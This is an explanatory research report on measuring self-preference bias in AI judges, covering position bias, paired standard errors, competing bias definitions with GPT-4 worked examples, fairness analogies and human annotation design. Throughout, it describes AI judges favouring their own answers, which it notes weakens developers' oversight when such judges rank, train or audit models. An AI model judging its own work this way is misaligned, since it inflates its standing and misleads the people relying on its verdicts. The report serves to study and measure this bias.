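# Separating favouritism from quality when measuring bias in AI judges: human annotation, bootstrap intervals and small samples

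## AI judges, and why preferring one's own answer is not yet bias

An AI judge is a language model used to score answers or pick the better of two. The answers usually come from other language models, but sometimes from the judge itself. Researchers turned to AI judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post, have no answer key for a program to check replies against. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another.

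Developers use AI judges to rank models on benchmarks, to supply the reward signal when training new models, and to audit models for unsafe behaviour. A judge that favours its own answers ranks its own model too high, and developers who rely on its verdicts to train or audit models have weaker oversight than they think.

Many judges pick their own answers more often than not. Whether that is a bias depends on how good those answers are, which the judge's verdicts alone cannot show.

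### From prompt to preference score

AI judges mainly work in two formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or, in some versions, declares a tie. In single-answer scoring, it receives one answer and returns a grade, for instance from 1 to 5. Zheng and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, while separate grades can miss small differences between two answers and may shift more when the judge model changes.

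A researcher can record a judge's verdict or the probabilities behind it. Language models produce text by assigning a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word). Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, told their judges to reply with only "1" or "2", then took the probabilities of those two tokens and rescaled them to add up to one. A judge that gives 0.6 to "1" and 0.2 to "2" prefers the first answer with a confidence of 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. For grades, they averaged the numbers 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability.

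The probabilities a judge assigns to its possible verdicts are less noisy than a single verdict. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, and using probabilities removes two thirds of the variance in the average score. This method works only when the judge gives its verdict in the first token. When a judge reasons at length before deciding, researchers have to sample several verdicts and average them.

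The order of the answers also affects judges' verdicts. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showed the two similar answers to a judge, and then swapped them. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in 23.8%. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart, but position bias has persisted in later models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Bellibatlu (2026) found an "always-A" pattern in eight of nine judges on pairwise tasks.

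The standard remedy is to run every pair in both orders. Panickssery and colleagues average the two confidences, so a judge that gives its own answer 0.9 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second scores 0.7. Zheng and colleagues use a stricter rule and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) likewise treats two contradictory verdicts as a tie. A judge that always picks the first answer produces only ties under the strict rule, which any reader will notice, but scores 0.5 under averaging, the same as a competent judge that finds the two answers equally good.

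### Preference and quality

An AI judge shows self-preference when it chooses its own answers over others' or scores them higher, whether or not they are better. An answer is the judge's "own" if the same model wrote it; Panickssery and colleagues explicitly do not claim that a model has any notion of itself. Self-preference bias is the part of self-preference that the quality of the answers does not justify.

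If an AI judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own on 70, whether it is biased depends on how many of its answers are actually better. If 70 are better, its preference shows no bias. If only 50 are better, it has a bias of 20 percentage points in its own favour, and if 80 are better, it underrates itself by 10 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that beats a much weaker rival every time and so may rightly prefer itself every time.

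Answer quality is a confounder here. Strong models tend to write better answers, and a sound judge picks better answers, so a raw preference rate mixes merit with favouritism. Separating the two requires a quality reference, which is an independent verdict on which answer is better, from human annotators, other models or an answer key. *Play Favorites* (2025) informally defines a judge as biased if it scores its own outputs above equally good outputs from other models, with a reliable independent judge deciding which outputs are equally good.

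Controlling for quality can change the result. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections made by models rather than prose they had generated, because style and quality are hard to separate in prose. When the judges did not know whose selection they were scoring, self-preference disappeared. Once the analysis also controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each judge, a small effect remained in the opposite direction. But quality does not always account for the preference. In a medical evaluation, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge favoured its own model's answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the weakest.

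### Two kinds of error

An estimate of self-preference bias is how often the judge picks its own answer minus how often the quality reference picks that same answer. The estimate can be wrong in two ways, which need different fixes.

A poor reference for quality causes systematic error. Suppose the judge's answers are better half the time, but the reference overrates long answers and, because the judge writes long ones, rates them better 60% of the time. If the judge picks its own answers 70% of the time, its bias appears to be 10 points when it is actually 20. Adding more questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error. Consulting more models may not help either. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) notes that adding judges and reversing the order reduce the variation among judges but do not remove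 any bias they share. It found one such bias, in which AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour agreed with the model's description of itself, while human ratings of the same samples did not.

Sampling error comes from having few items. The questions in a study are a draw from all the questions that the researchers might have asked, and another draw would have given a somewhat different figure. More items do cure this. The standard error measures its usual size: roughly, how far an estimate tends to fall from the value that unlimited items would give. For a share *s* of *n* independent items it is

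√(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*).

A preference of 70% on 50 items has a standard error of 6.5 points; on 5,000 items it has one of 0.65. A 95% confidence interval is a range from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. With enough items, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors will do, which for 70% of 50 gives roughly 57% to 83%. (For more complicated estimates researchers often use the bootstrap, redrawing their own data many times to see how much the result moves.)

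The usual interval covers only sampling error. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a judge placed its own answer on average 1.22 positions closer to first than the other judges placed it, with a 95% interval of 1.18 to 1.26. An interval this narrow almost rules out the possibility that the gap came from the particular questions sampled. It does not show that the other judges ranked the answer correctly, and it would be just as narrow if they all shared the same mistaken taste.

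Two features of the data change the standard error. The first is pairing. Suppose that on 50 items the judge picks its own answer 35 times and the reference picks it 25 times. Treating these as two unrelated percentages gives the 20-point gap a standard error of 9.6 points and an interval from about 1 to 39. But the judge and the reference assess the same answers, and they will mostly agree. A paired comparison uses this by averaging the differences on each item, and it needs no extra data. If the two disagree on only 14 items, 12 of them in the judge's own favour, the standard error drops to 7.0 points and the interval runs from about 6 to 34.

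Clustering usually makes the true standard error larger than the ordinary formula suggests. Data are clustered when observations share an item, a rater or a prompt and so are not independent. For example, five verdicts on summaries of the same news article may provide little more information than one. Miller cites DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions are based on only 588 passages. For one set of real results, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44, while a formula that allows for the shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as large. Standard errors that are too small seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that those in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

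### Early readings of raw preference

Papers from 2023 and early 2024 often treated a judge's raw preference for its own answers as bias. Zheng and colleagues, whose work was among the earliest, instead compared judges with human voters. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans gave it, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and some judges also favoured other models. Because the data were limited and the differences small, Zheng and colleagues declined to say whether the bias existed.

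In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) had 16 models compare one another's answers to 50 questions and counted how often each preferred its own. They called this preference "egocentric bias", on the assumption that an unbiased judge would choose itself and others equally. GPT-4 scored 0.78, against 0.24 for random choice. Koo and colleagues acknowledged that some models write better answers, so they checked quality with BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer. All the models scored between about 0.81 and 0.86, and they took this narrow range as a sign that quality was not the explanation. But BERTScore barely separated GPT-4 from models with 7 billion parameters, so it may be too blunt to detect the difference in quality.

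Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023), in *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, arranged their scores in a grid, with judges along one side and the models that wrote the summaries along the other. The highest scores tended to lie on the diagonal, where a model judged its own summaries. This is better evidence of favouritism than a single preference rate, because quality alone should raise a model's scores with every judge, not just with itself. Liu and colleagues also checked scores against existing human ratings, but only for some of the models.

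The first version of the paper by Panickssery and colleagues (April 2024) used the same idea in an argument that needs no human data. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (a small open model from Meta) summarised 1,000 news articles from each of two collections and then judged the summaries in pairs. For each pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1.

To see why that is informative, call the models A and B and let both judge the same pairs of summaries. Write *a* for the rate at which A picks A's summary, *b* for the rate at which B picks B's, and *q* for the unknown share of pairs in which A's summary really is better. A's bias is *a* − *q*. B's summary is better in the remaining 1 − *q* of pairs, so B's bias is *b* − (1 − *q*). Adding the two gives

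(*a* − *q*) + (*b* − 1 + *q*) = *a* + *b* − 1.

When two judges compare the same pairs of answers, one written by each judge, the rates at which they pick their own answers should add up to 1 if neither is biased, whatever the quality of the answers. If the sum exceeds 1, the two biases together are positive, and at least one judge picks its own answers too often.

It does not follow which of them exaggerates. Suppose A picks itself 70% of the time and B picks itself 50% of the time. The sum is 1.2, the total bias is 20 points, and all of these divisions fit:

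| Share of pairs in which A's summary is better | A's bias (points) | B's bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −10 | +30 |
| 70% | 0 | +20 |
| 60% | +10 | +10 |
| 50% | +20 | 0 |

Larger panels have the same limit. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) uses a fully crossed design to test whether judges favour answers from their own model family. This design can show that one family's judges rate its answers higher than the rest of the panel does, but without a quality reference it cannot show whether those judges are too generous or the others too harsh.

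A positive total need not come from favouritism. Suppose A's summaries are better 90% of the time and A, judging perfectly, picks them 90% of the time, while B always picks whichever summary comes first. Averaged over both orders, B scores 0.5. The sum is 1.4, so the formula gives B a bias of 40 points, even though B would have given the same 0.5 to any author. Llama 2 came close to behaving like B. It reversed its verdict in 89% of cases when the order changed, against 58% for GPT-3.5 and 25% for GPT-4, and its self-preference scores were 0.511 and 0.505 on the two collections. Its sum with GPT-4 would therefore exceed 1 if GPT-4 simply preferred its own summaries to Llama 2's, and GPT-4's may well have been better.

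Panickssery and colleagues also inferred that, on part of the data, both models in a pair must prefer their own summaries. This holds for yes-or-no choices. If the models choose their own summaries in fractions *a* and *b* of cases, both must do so in at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. The inference fails for averaged confidences. If A has a confidence of 0.9 in its own summary and B has a confidence of 0.2 in its own, the sum is 1.1, but B still prefers A's summary. Panickssery and colleagues granted that self-preference can be justified when the model's text is better, and left controlling for quality to future work. They added a human evaluation in the later conference version.

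## Definitions of bias that take quality into account

AI judges can score their own work higher or lower than other models' work. Among the ten judges that Chae and colleagues tested, Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than other models', GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, Grok 4.3 0.67 points lower and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B 0.90 points lower. These differences do not account for the quality of the selections. Defining bias requires knowing which answer in each pair is better according to the quality reference and which one the judge picks. Leaving ties aside, each of these has two possible values, so a whole study fits into a table of four counts. Three definitions in current use all draw on these counts, but they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

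### Three definitions on one table

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives the four counts for GPT-4, based on 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Eight of the models that wrote the answers also served as judges, and each explained its view before naming answer A or B. Wataoka and colleagues took the probabilities of the two letters at that point and averaged them over both orders of the answers. The models are old and serve here only as an example.

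| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 | 1,960 |
| Humans preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 | 278 |
| Total | 2,012 | 226 | 2,238 |

Humans preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs, or 87.6%. Roytburg and colleagues write Acc (for accuracy) for this share, meaning how often the reference prefers the judge's own answer. Two more rates describe what the judge does in each row. The rate of recognised merit, *R*, is how often the judge picks its own answer when the reference prefers it, and the harmful self-preference rate, *H*, is how often the judge picks its own answer when the reference prefers the other:

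*R* = 1,852/1,960 = 94.5%

*H* = 160/278 = 57.6%

The win-rate surplus is the difference used in the examples so far, the judge's rate of picking its own answer minus the reference's. Roytburg and colleagues take it as their basic definition of bias. GPT-4 picked its own answer 2,012 times and the human voters picked it 1,960 times, so

surplus = 2,012/2,238 − 1,960/2,238 = 52/2,238 = 2.3 points.

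The equal-opportunity gap is the definition that Wataoka and colleagues proposed. It is the judge's agreement with the reference when the reference prefers the judge's answer, minus its agreement when the reference prefers the other answer. GPT-4 agreed with 1,852 of the 1,960 votes for itself and with 118 of the 278 votes against itself:

gap = *R* − (1 − *H*) = 0.945 − 0.425 = 0.52.

A gap of 0 means equal agreement in both cases, and a gap of 1 means the judge always picks its own answer. GPT-4 had the largest gap of the eight judges. Three weak models (oasst-pythia-12b, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b) had slightly negative gaps, which Wataoka and colleagues took as a sign that these models tend to underrate their own answers.

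The third definition is the harmful rate *H* alone, here 58%. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* calls it the harmful self-preference propensity, computes it separately against each rival model and averages the results. Ties count in the denominator but not the numerator, so a judge that always picks the first answer has a harmful rate of zero. With the averaged probabilities that Roytburg and colleagues use, the same judge would have a rate of 50%.

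"Harmful" is a strong word for some of these cases. In one example from Wataoka and colleagues, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer first explained that it could not see the user's surroundings and then listed some common blue things, while GPT-3.5's answer went straight to the list. The voter preferred GPT-3.5's shorter answer, and GPT-4 preferred its own. In the cases they examined, the disagreement was often about style rather than clear factual errors.

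All three definitions also work for family bias, with "an answer from the judge's own model family" in place of "the judge's own answer". Family bias is the only kind of preference that can arise in *Who Judges Matters*, because its judges never scored their own output.

### Why the same counts look both large and small

GPT-4's bias is 2.3 points by one definition and 52 by another, and GPT-4 picked its own answer in most of the pairs where humans thought that answer was worse. All three results are calculated correctly, and a decomposition by Roytburg and colleagues shows how they are related.

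A judge's picks of its own answer come from two sets of pairs. Where its answer is the better one, it picks itself at rate *R*; where its answer is the worse one, it picks itself at rate *H*. Its overall rate of picking itself is therefore Acc × *R* + (1 − Acc) × *H*. Subtracting Acc gives

surplus = (1 − Acc) × *H* − Acc × (1 − *R*).

Roytburg and colleagues call the first term unearned credit and the second unrecognised merit. GPT-4 gained 7.1 points (0.124 × 0.576) from unearned credit and lost 4.8 points (0.876 × 0.055) to unrecognised merit, a net gain of 2.3 points.

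The surplus is small partly because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-4 contradicted the human vote in 268 pairs, 160 times in its own favour and 108 times against itself, and the surplus counts only the difference of 52. The surplus also had little room to grow, because humans preferred GPT-4 in 87.6% of the pairs. Even a judge that picked itself every time could not have had a surplus above 12.4 points. The gap, by contrast, gives the 278 pairs that GPT-4 lost in the human vote the same weight as the 1,960 that it won, and GPT-4 wrongly chose itself in 160 of those 278.

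When the judge's answers win half the votes, the decomposition reduces to (*R* + *H* − 1)/2, which is half the gap. If GPT-4's rivals had been as strong as it was and its two rates had stayed the same, its surplus would have been 26 points. But the rates might have changed, as a later calculation will show.

The table below gives the figures some extreme judges would have had on GPT-4's 2,238 pairs, to show what each definition measures.

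| Judge | Surplus (points) | Gap | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always agrees with the human vote | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Flips a coin | −37.6 | 0 | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 2.3 | 0.52 | 58% |
| Always picks its own answer | 12.4 | 1 | 100% |

The coin picks answers without regard to who wrote them, but only the gap gives it a bias of zero. The surplus makes it look strongly biased against its own answers, because they are usually better and it doesn't favour them. The harmful rate makes it look nearly as biased towards its own answers as GPT-4.

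Roytburg and colleagues argue that *H* is the quantity that matters, since the other terms in the decomposition merely offset it. A judge that often errs in both directions can have a surplus of zero and still pass many of its own bad answers, which is a good reason not to rely on the surplus alone. But *H* includes every error of one kind, even those the judge would have made no matter who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues accept this, and compare *H* with the judge's verdicts on equally inferior answers by other models. Most of the apparent bias disappears in this comparison.

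These figures also differ in precision. If the pairs are independent, a paired 95% interval for GPT-4's surplus runs from about 0.9 to 3.8 points, so GPT-4 picked itself somewhat more often than the voters picked it. The harmful rate is based on only 278 pairs, and its interval runs from about 52% to 63%. The harmful rate and the gap both depend on comparisons the judge lost, and a strong judge loses few, so only a large study will include many of them.

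### Equal opportunity as a fairness concept

The gap comes from research on discrimination by algorithms. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, considered decisions such as whether to grant a loan. An older criterion, demographic parity, requires a lender to approve the same share of applicants from every group. Hardt and colleagues objected that it can forbid even a perfect lender, one that approves exactly those who will repay, if the groups repay at different rates. Their alternative, equal opportunity, looks only at applicants who would repay and requires that they have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to:

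P(loan | would repay, group 0) = P(loan | would repay, group 1).

A stricter version, equalised odds, also requires equal treatment of those who would default.

Wataoka and colleagues applied equal opportunity to AI judges. Who wrote the answer takes the place of the applicant's group, the human vote takes the place of repayment, and being the better answer corresponds to being creditworthy. The gap is the difference between the two sides of the equation. They preferred this measure to demographic parity because an AI judge is supposed to stand in for human evaluators and should therefore agree with them. They also computed a parity score, which is how often a judge picks its own answer minus how often it picks the other. GPT-4 scored 0.749, but they warn that this number ignores quality and is not evidence of unfairness. They also note that if the human votes are biased, the equal opportunity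 measure will be biased too.

In pairwise judging, the stricter criterion adds nothing, because both equations hold whenever the gap is zero. A judge that rejects its own better answer accepts the other model's worse one, so the same mistake lowers the acceptance rate for its own good answers and raises the rate for other models' bad answers.

A perfect judge has a gap of zero however often its own answers win, but quality can still affect the gap when a judge makes mistakes. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) use the same formula for models that choose between two versions of a résumé summary. They argue that superior quality alone cannot explain a positive value, which is true only if the judge makes no mistakes.

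### A fair judge with a large gap

The following calculation is original to this report. Suppose each pair of answers has a true difference in quality, which is positive when the judge's own answer is better. A human voter and the judge each estimate this difference, with independent random errors of the same typical size, and each picks the judge's answer if their estimate is above zero. Authorship plays no role in either the estimates or the choices.

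Suppose the true differences and the errors follow bell curves and the two impressions have a correlation of 0.6, so 60% of the variation in each impression reflects real differences between pairs and 40% is error. Suppose also that the judge's answers win 87.6% of the human votes, as GPT-4's did. The average impression must then be 1.155 standard deviations above zero.

The judge's impressions follow the same curve as the human's, so the judge also picks its own answer 87.6% of the time, and the surplus is exactly zero. For two bell curves with a correlation of 0.6, both impressions fall below zero with probability 0.052. The human prefers the other answer in 12.4% of pairs, so the judge's agreement in those pairs is 0.052/0.124, or 0.42. Both impressions lie above zero with probability 1 − 0.124 − 0.124 + 0.052 = 0.804, so the judge's agreement when the human prefers its answer is 0.804/0.876,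 or 0.92. The gap is 0.50 and the harmful rate is 58%, compared with 0.52 and 58% for GPT-4.

This happens because a vote against a usually better model is weak evidence that its answer is worse. The judge's answers are much better on average, so when a voter prefers the other answer, the two are often close in quality or the voter has made a mistake. In this calculation, the judge's answer is still slightly better on average in such pairs, by 0.16 standard deviations of the impressions. The judge's error is independent of the voter's, so the judge picks its own answer in more than half of these pairs.

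Changing the share of votes that the judge's answers win, and nothing else, changes the gap:

| Share of human votes won by the judge's answers | Agreement when humans prefer the judge's answer | Agreement when humans prefer the other | Gap | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.87 | −0.38 | 13% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 30% |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 42% |
| 87.6% | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 58% |

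All four judges are equally fair and equally accurate in their impressions, and all have a surplus of zero. Yet the gap makes the weakest model appear biased against itself and the strongest biased towards itself. The harmful rate also rises with the strength of the model, so a finding that stronger models have higher harmful rates, like the one on checkable tasks in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, does not by itself show that they favour themselves more.

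A fair judge can also produce GPT-4's surplus of 2.3 points. If the judge's errors have slightly more than half the variance of a single voter's, with everything else as before, it picks its own answer 89.9% of the time, as GPT-4 did. It then agrees with 94% of the votes for its own answer and 41% of the votes against it, close to GPT-4's 94.5% and 42.5%. A judge with less variable errors than individual voters will side with the better model more often than they do, and this appears as bias in the surplus.

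The calculation gives only one possible account of GPT-4's behaviour, because a different judge produces exactly the same percentages. This judge makes errors as large as the voter's, in a setting where the two impressions have a correlation of 0.66, and adds a constant bonus of 0.12 standard deviations to its own answers. It is biased and the steadier judge is not, but no amount of data of this kind could distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues proved a similar general result about their own criterion. They described two lenders' scores, one that uses the applicant's group directly and one that uses only a relevant characteristic, such as wealth, that happens to differ between groups. The two scores can have the same statistical relationship to group and repayment, so no test based only on score, group and outcome can distinguish them.

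### Unequal base rates

This problem is familiar in the fairness literature. A group's base rate is how common the outcome is in that group, such as the share of borrowers who repay or, here, the share of pairs in which an author's answer is better. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) shows that when base rates differ, a decision-maker who applies one standard to everybody will usually still have different error rates for different groups.

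The main example is the decision whether to detain a defendant before trial. In data from Broward County, Florida, 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later rearrested for a violent offence (an imperfect measure of how many committed one). Suppose a court detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 25%. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, a larger share of black defendants than white defendants are above that threshold, so the false positive rates differ even though the threshold is the same. To equalise the rates with the least harm, the court would have to apply two standards, a threshold of 17% for black defendants and 31% for white defendants.

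Economists call this difficulty infra-marginality. Discrimination concerns the margin, the point at which a decision changes from no to yes. Error rates average over all cases on either side of the margin, so they depend on how many lie near it and how many lie far away. For an AI judge, the margin is the difference in quality at which it switches from choosing the other answer to choosing its own. A fair judge switches at zero, while a self-preferring judge switches when its own answer is still somewhat worse. The gap does not measure this switching point directly.

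Corbett-Davies and Goel also found that making predictions worse can sometimes equalise error rates. In the Broward data, the false positive rates became equal once the risk scores for black defendants were barely better than chance. The coin-flipping judge, whose gap is zero, is another example.

Reading the table by columns instead of rows has the same problem, and in GPT-4's case it reverses the conclusion. Humans agreed with GPT-4 in 1,852 of the 2,012 cases (92%) where it picked its own answer, but in only 118 of the 226 cases (52%) where it picked the other answer. Discrimination researchers call this kind of comparison an outcome test. If a bank's loans to one group are repaid more often than its loans to another, the usual inference is that the bank holds the first group to a higher standard. By that reasoning, GPT-4 held its own answers to a higher standard than other models' answers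 and was biased against itself.

The fair judge in the calculation would also fail this test, with 92% and 42%. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) analysed 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can also mislead in practice.

A large gap can also come from a judge's taste. *Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-3.5 to compare stories and summaries by older systems, so neither judge had written any of the texts. With one of the prompts, Gemini agreed with humans 80.2% of the time when they preferred the first system's text and 42.8% when they preferred the second's, a gap of 0.37. With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 agreed with them 65.7% and 67.7% of the time, respectively.

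Differences in quality between the systems can hardly account for all of Gemini's gap, although Gao and colleagues explain it that way. Their overall accuracy figure implies that humans preferred the first system's text in only about 48% of the pairs, while Gemini picked it in about 68%. Base rates alone would not produce a surplus of 20 points, so Gemini must have favoured the first system's texts for some other reason. If those texts had been Gemini's own, a researcher would probably have called this self-preference.

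To go beyond the four counts, Wataoka and colleagues measured the perplexity of each answer (how surprising the text is to a model) for the six judges whose internal probabilities they could obtain, which excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Most of these judges favoured unsurprising text more strongly than humans did, and a model's own answers are usually unsurprising to it. At a given perplexity, four of the six picked their own answers about as often as other models', so their bias seems to be towards familiar text, whoever wrote it.

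### What each definition is good for

For correcting a leaderboard, the surplus is the natural quantity, because a leaderboard reports win rates and the surplus is the error in a win rate. If GPT-4 had been the only judge of these 2,238 pairs, it would have credited itself with 89.9% instead of 87.6%. Whether favouritism or something else caused the error makes no difference to the correction. Gao and colleagues write the judge's reported win rate *k* as a function of the true one, *p*, which in the notation used above is

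*k* = *p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *H*.

Solving for *p* gives the corrected win rate:

*p* = (*k* − *H*)/(*R* − *H*).

With GPT-4's figures, the formula gives (0.899 − 0.576)/(0.945 − 0.576), or 87.6%, as it should. It is useful when humans have voted on some of the pairs and the judge has voted on all of them. But it magnifies errors. Because the denominator is only 0.37, an error of 1 point in *k* becomes an error of 2.7 points in *p*.

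The two rates must also come from a comparison like the one that needs correcting. If GPT-4 compared its own answers with those of an equally strong rival and picked its own half the time, the rates from the table above would give a "corrected" win rate of −20%, which is impossible. Gao and colleagues had mixed results when they used rates from other pairs of systems. Their best overall method reduced the average error on one set of summaries from 16.7 to 11.0 points, but on one of their two sets of stories the error rose slightly, from 7.9 to 8.1.

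The harmful rate is more useful where individual verdicts matter. A developer who has a model check its own work before release, or who trains a model on its own verdicts, needs to know how often the model accepts a worse answer, and errors in the other direction do not offset these failures. GPT-4's harmful rate is 58% of the pairs in which humans preferred the other answer, or 7% of all pairs. Both figures are needed because the first describes how the judge handles such pairs and the second how often the failure occurs. The harmful rate can measure detection without any assumption about motive, but using it to measure favouritism requires a control, such as the judge's treatment of other models' bad answers.

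The gap looks best suited to comparing judges with one another, because it does not depend directly on the mix of won and lost pairs and does not make random judging look like modesty. The comparison works if the judges' own answers win similar shares of the votes. Otherwise, ranking judges by their gaps may partly rank them by the quality of their answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* criticises earlier work for letting different judges face different opponents, and has every judge compare its answers with those of the same seven models. This removes one source of unfairness, but a strong judge's answers will still beat those of the seven models more often than a weak judge's will.

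Xu and colleagues' résumé study shows how much the choice of definition can matter in such comparisons. By the raw difference in selection rates, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of Llama 3.3 70B by 69 points, and GPT-4o favoured its own over Llama's by 45 points but preferred DeepSeek's to its own by 39. Once human votes served as the reference, none of the gaps between models was statistically significant. That is not evidence that the gaps are zero. Each comparison had three annotators with 30 pairs each, and the estimate for Llama against GPT-4o was 13 points with a 95% interval from −22 to 47. (Xu and colleagues also estimate the bias as a coefficient in a regression that controls for features of the text.)

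Another way to compare judges is to use only pairs in which the two answers are about equally good, so that the base rate is near one half for every judge. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) measure how often a judge picks its own answer in such pairs, then subtract a baseline measured on comparisons that do not include its own answers. They first exclude judges that cannot recognise the better answer when the difference in quality is large, including any that choose at random.

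Pairs that really are equal in quality are hard to find. In the fair-judge calculation, a judge whose answers win 87.6% of the votes still picks its own answer in 72% of the pairs where the human sees no difference at all. This is because the human's impression contains error, and in most of those pairs the judge's answer is in fact somewhat better.

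## Human annotators as the measure of quality

Researchers usually rely on human annotators to judge the quality of summaries, stories and other answers that a program cannot check. Annotators make mistakes too, and the way researchers collect their verdicts affects how biased an AI judge appears.

### Building the reference

Researchers can seldom afford human verdicts on every pair, so most studies annotate a sample. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, estimate that the 19,500 comparisons in one of their tests would cost about $82,000 with human experts and less than $7 with an AI judge. The win-rate surplus depends on the proportions of won and lost pairs the judge faces, which a random sample roughly preserves. *Who Judges Matters* used a stratified sample of 400 pairs, drawn from all six pairings of model families. Stratifying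 guarantees enough pairs of each kind, but the researcher has to reweight the results if the shares differ from those in the full data.

Dropping the cases on which annotators disagree is riskier. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of when models should apply a user's remembered preferences, kept only cases on which all three annotators agreed. That makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but in a bias study it would remove the close calls, where slight favouritism is most likely to change the verdict, and would probably make the bias look smaller than it is.

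Blinding means hiding who wrote each answer so that annotators cannot mark one down for its author, but the style remains visible. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers to compare short literary passages by people and by AI models. When the models worked from a prompt alone, the more confidently a detection program classed a passage as AI-written, the less likely the trained readers were to choose it. They may have marked passages down because they recognised them as AI-written, or they may just have disliked the clichés that make such prose recognisable. If annotators penalise a style for its origin, the win rate they give it falls, and a judge that rates that style highly looks more biased than it is.

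Chakrabarty and colleagues also randomised the order of the passages on every trial. If a study always put the judge's own answer first, that answer could win because of its position, and the bias would look too small.

Annotators and the judge should also answer the same question with the same information. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with human votes on answers to scientific questions. The people could open the cited papers, while the judges had only the answers. If a judge without the papers accepts its own answer despite a misleading citation, the error counts towards its measured bias, even though it could not have checked the citation.

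With a fixed budget, more annotators per pair means fewer pairs. If three annotators each pick the better answer 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority is right 78% of the time. But annotators have habits that persist across items, so a small group can bias a whole study. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the best number of annotators per item from 9 to 20 on a set of toxicity ratings. By contrast, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), which evaluated question-answering systems, checked only the first source cited for each sentence in order to cover more topics.

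The treatment of ties can greatly change the measured bias. Suppose annotators compare an AI judge's own answers with another model's in 100 pairs. They prefer the judge's answer in 45 pairs, prefer the other in 25 and call 30 a tie. The judge's answers have a win rate of 64% if the researcher drops the ties, 60% if each tie counts as half a win and 45% if ties count as losses. If the judge may not declare ties and picks its own answer in 64 of the 100 pairs, its surplus over the annotators' rate is 0, 4 or 19 percentage points, respectively. Counting ties as half a win is sensible when the judge can't declare them, since a fair judge that had to guess on tied pairs would pick its own answer in about half of them. Dropping the ties also works, provided the researcher drops the judge's verdicts on the same pairs.

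Researchers use attention checks to find annotators who are not really doing the task. *Who Judges Matters* set its exclusion criteria in advance and removed one of three annotators. That annotator gave nearly every verdict a confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5, wrote no notes (the other two wrote at least 229 each) and agreed with the others only slightly more often than chance. Low agreement was one of the criteria, so the agreement between the remaining two is partly a result of the exclusion rule.

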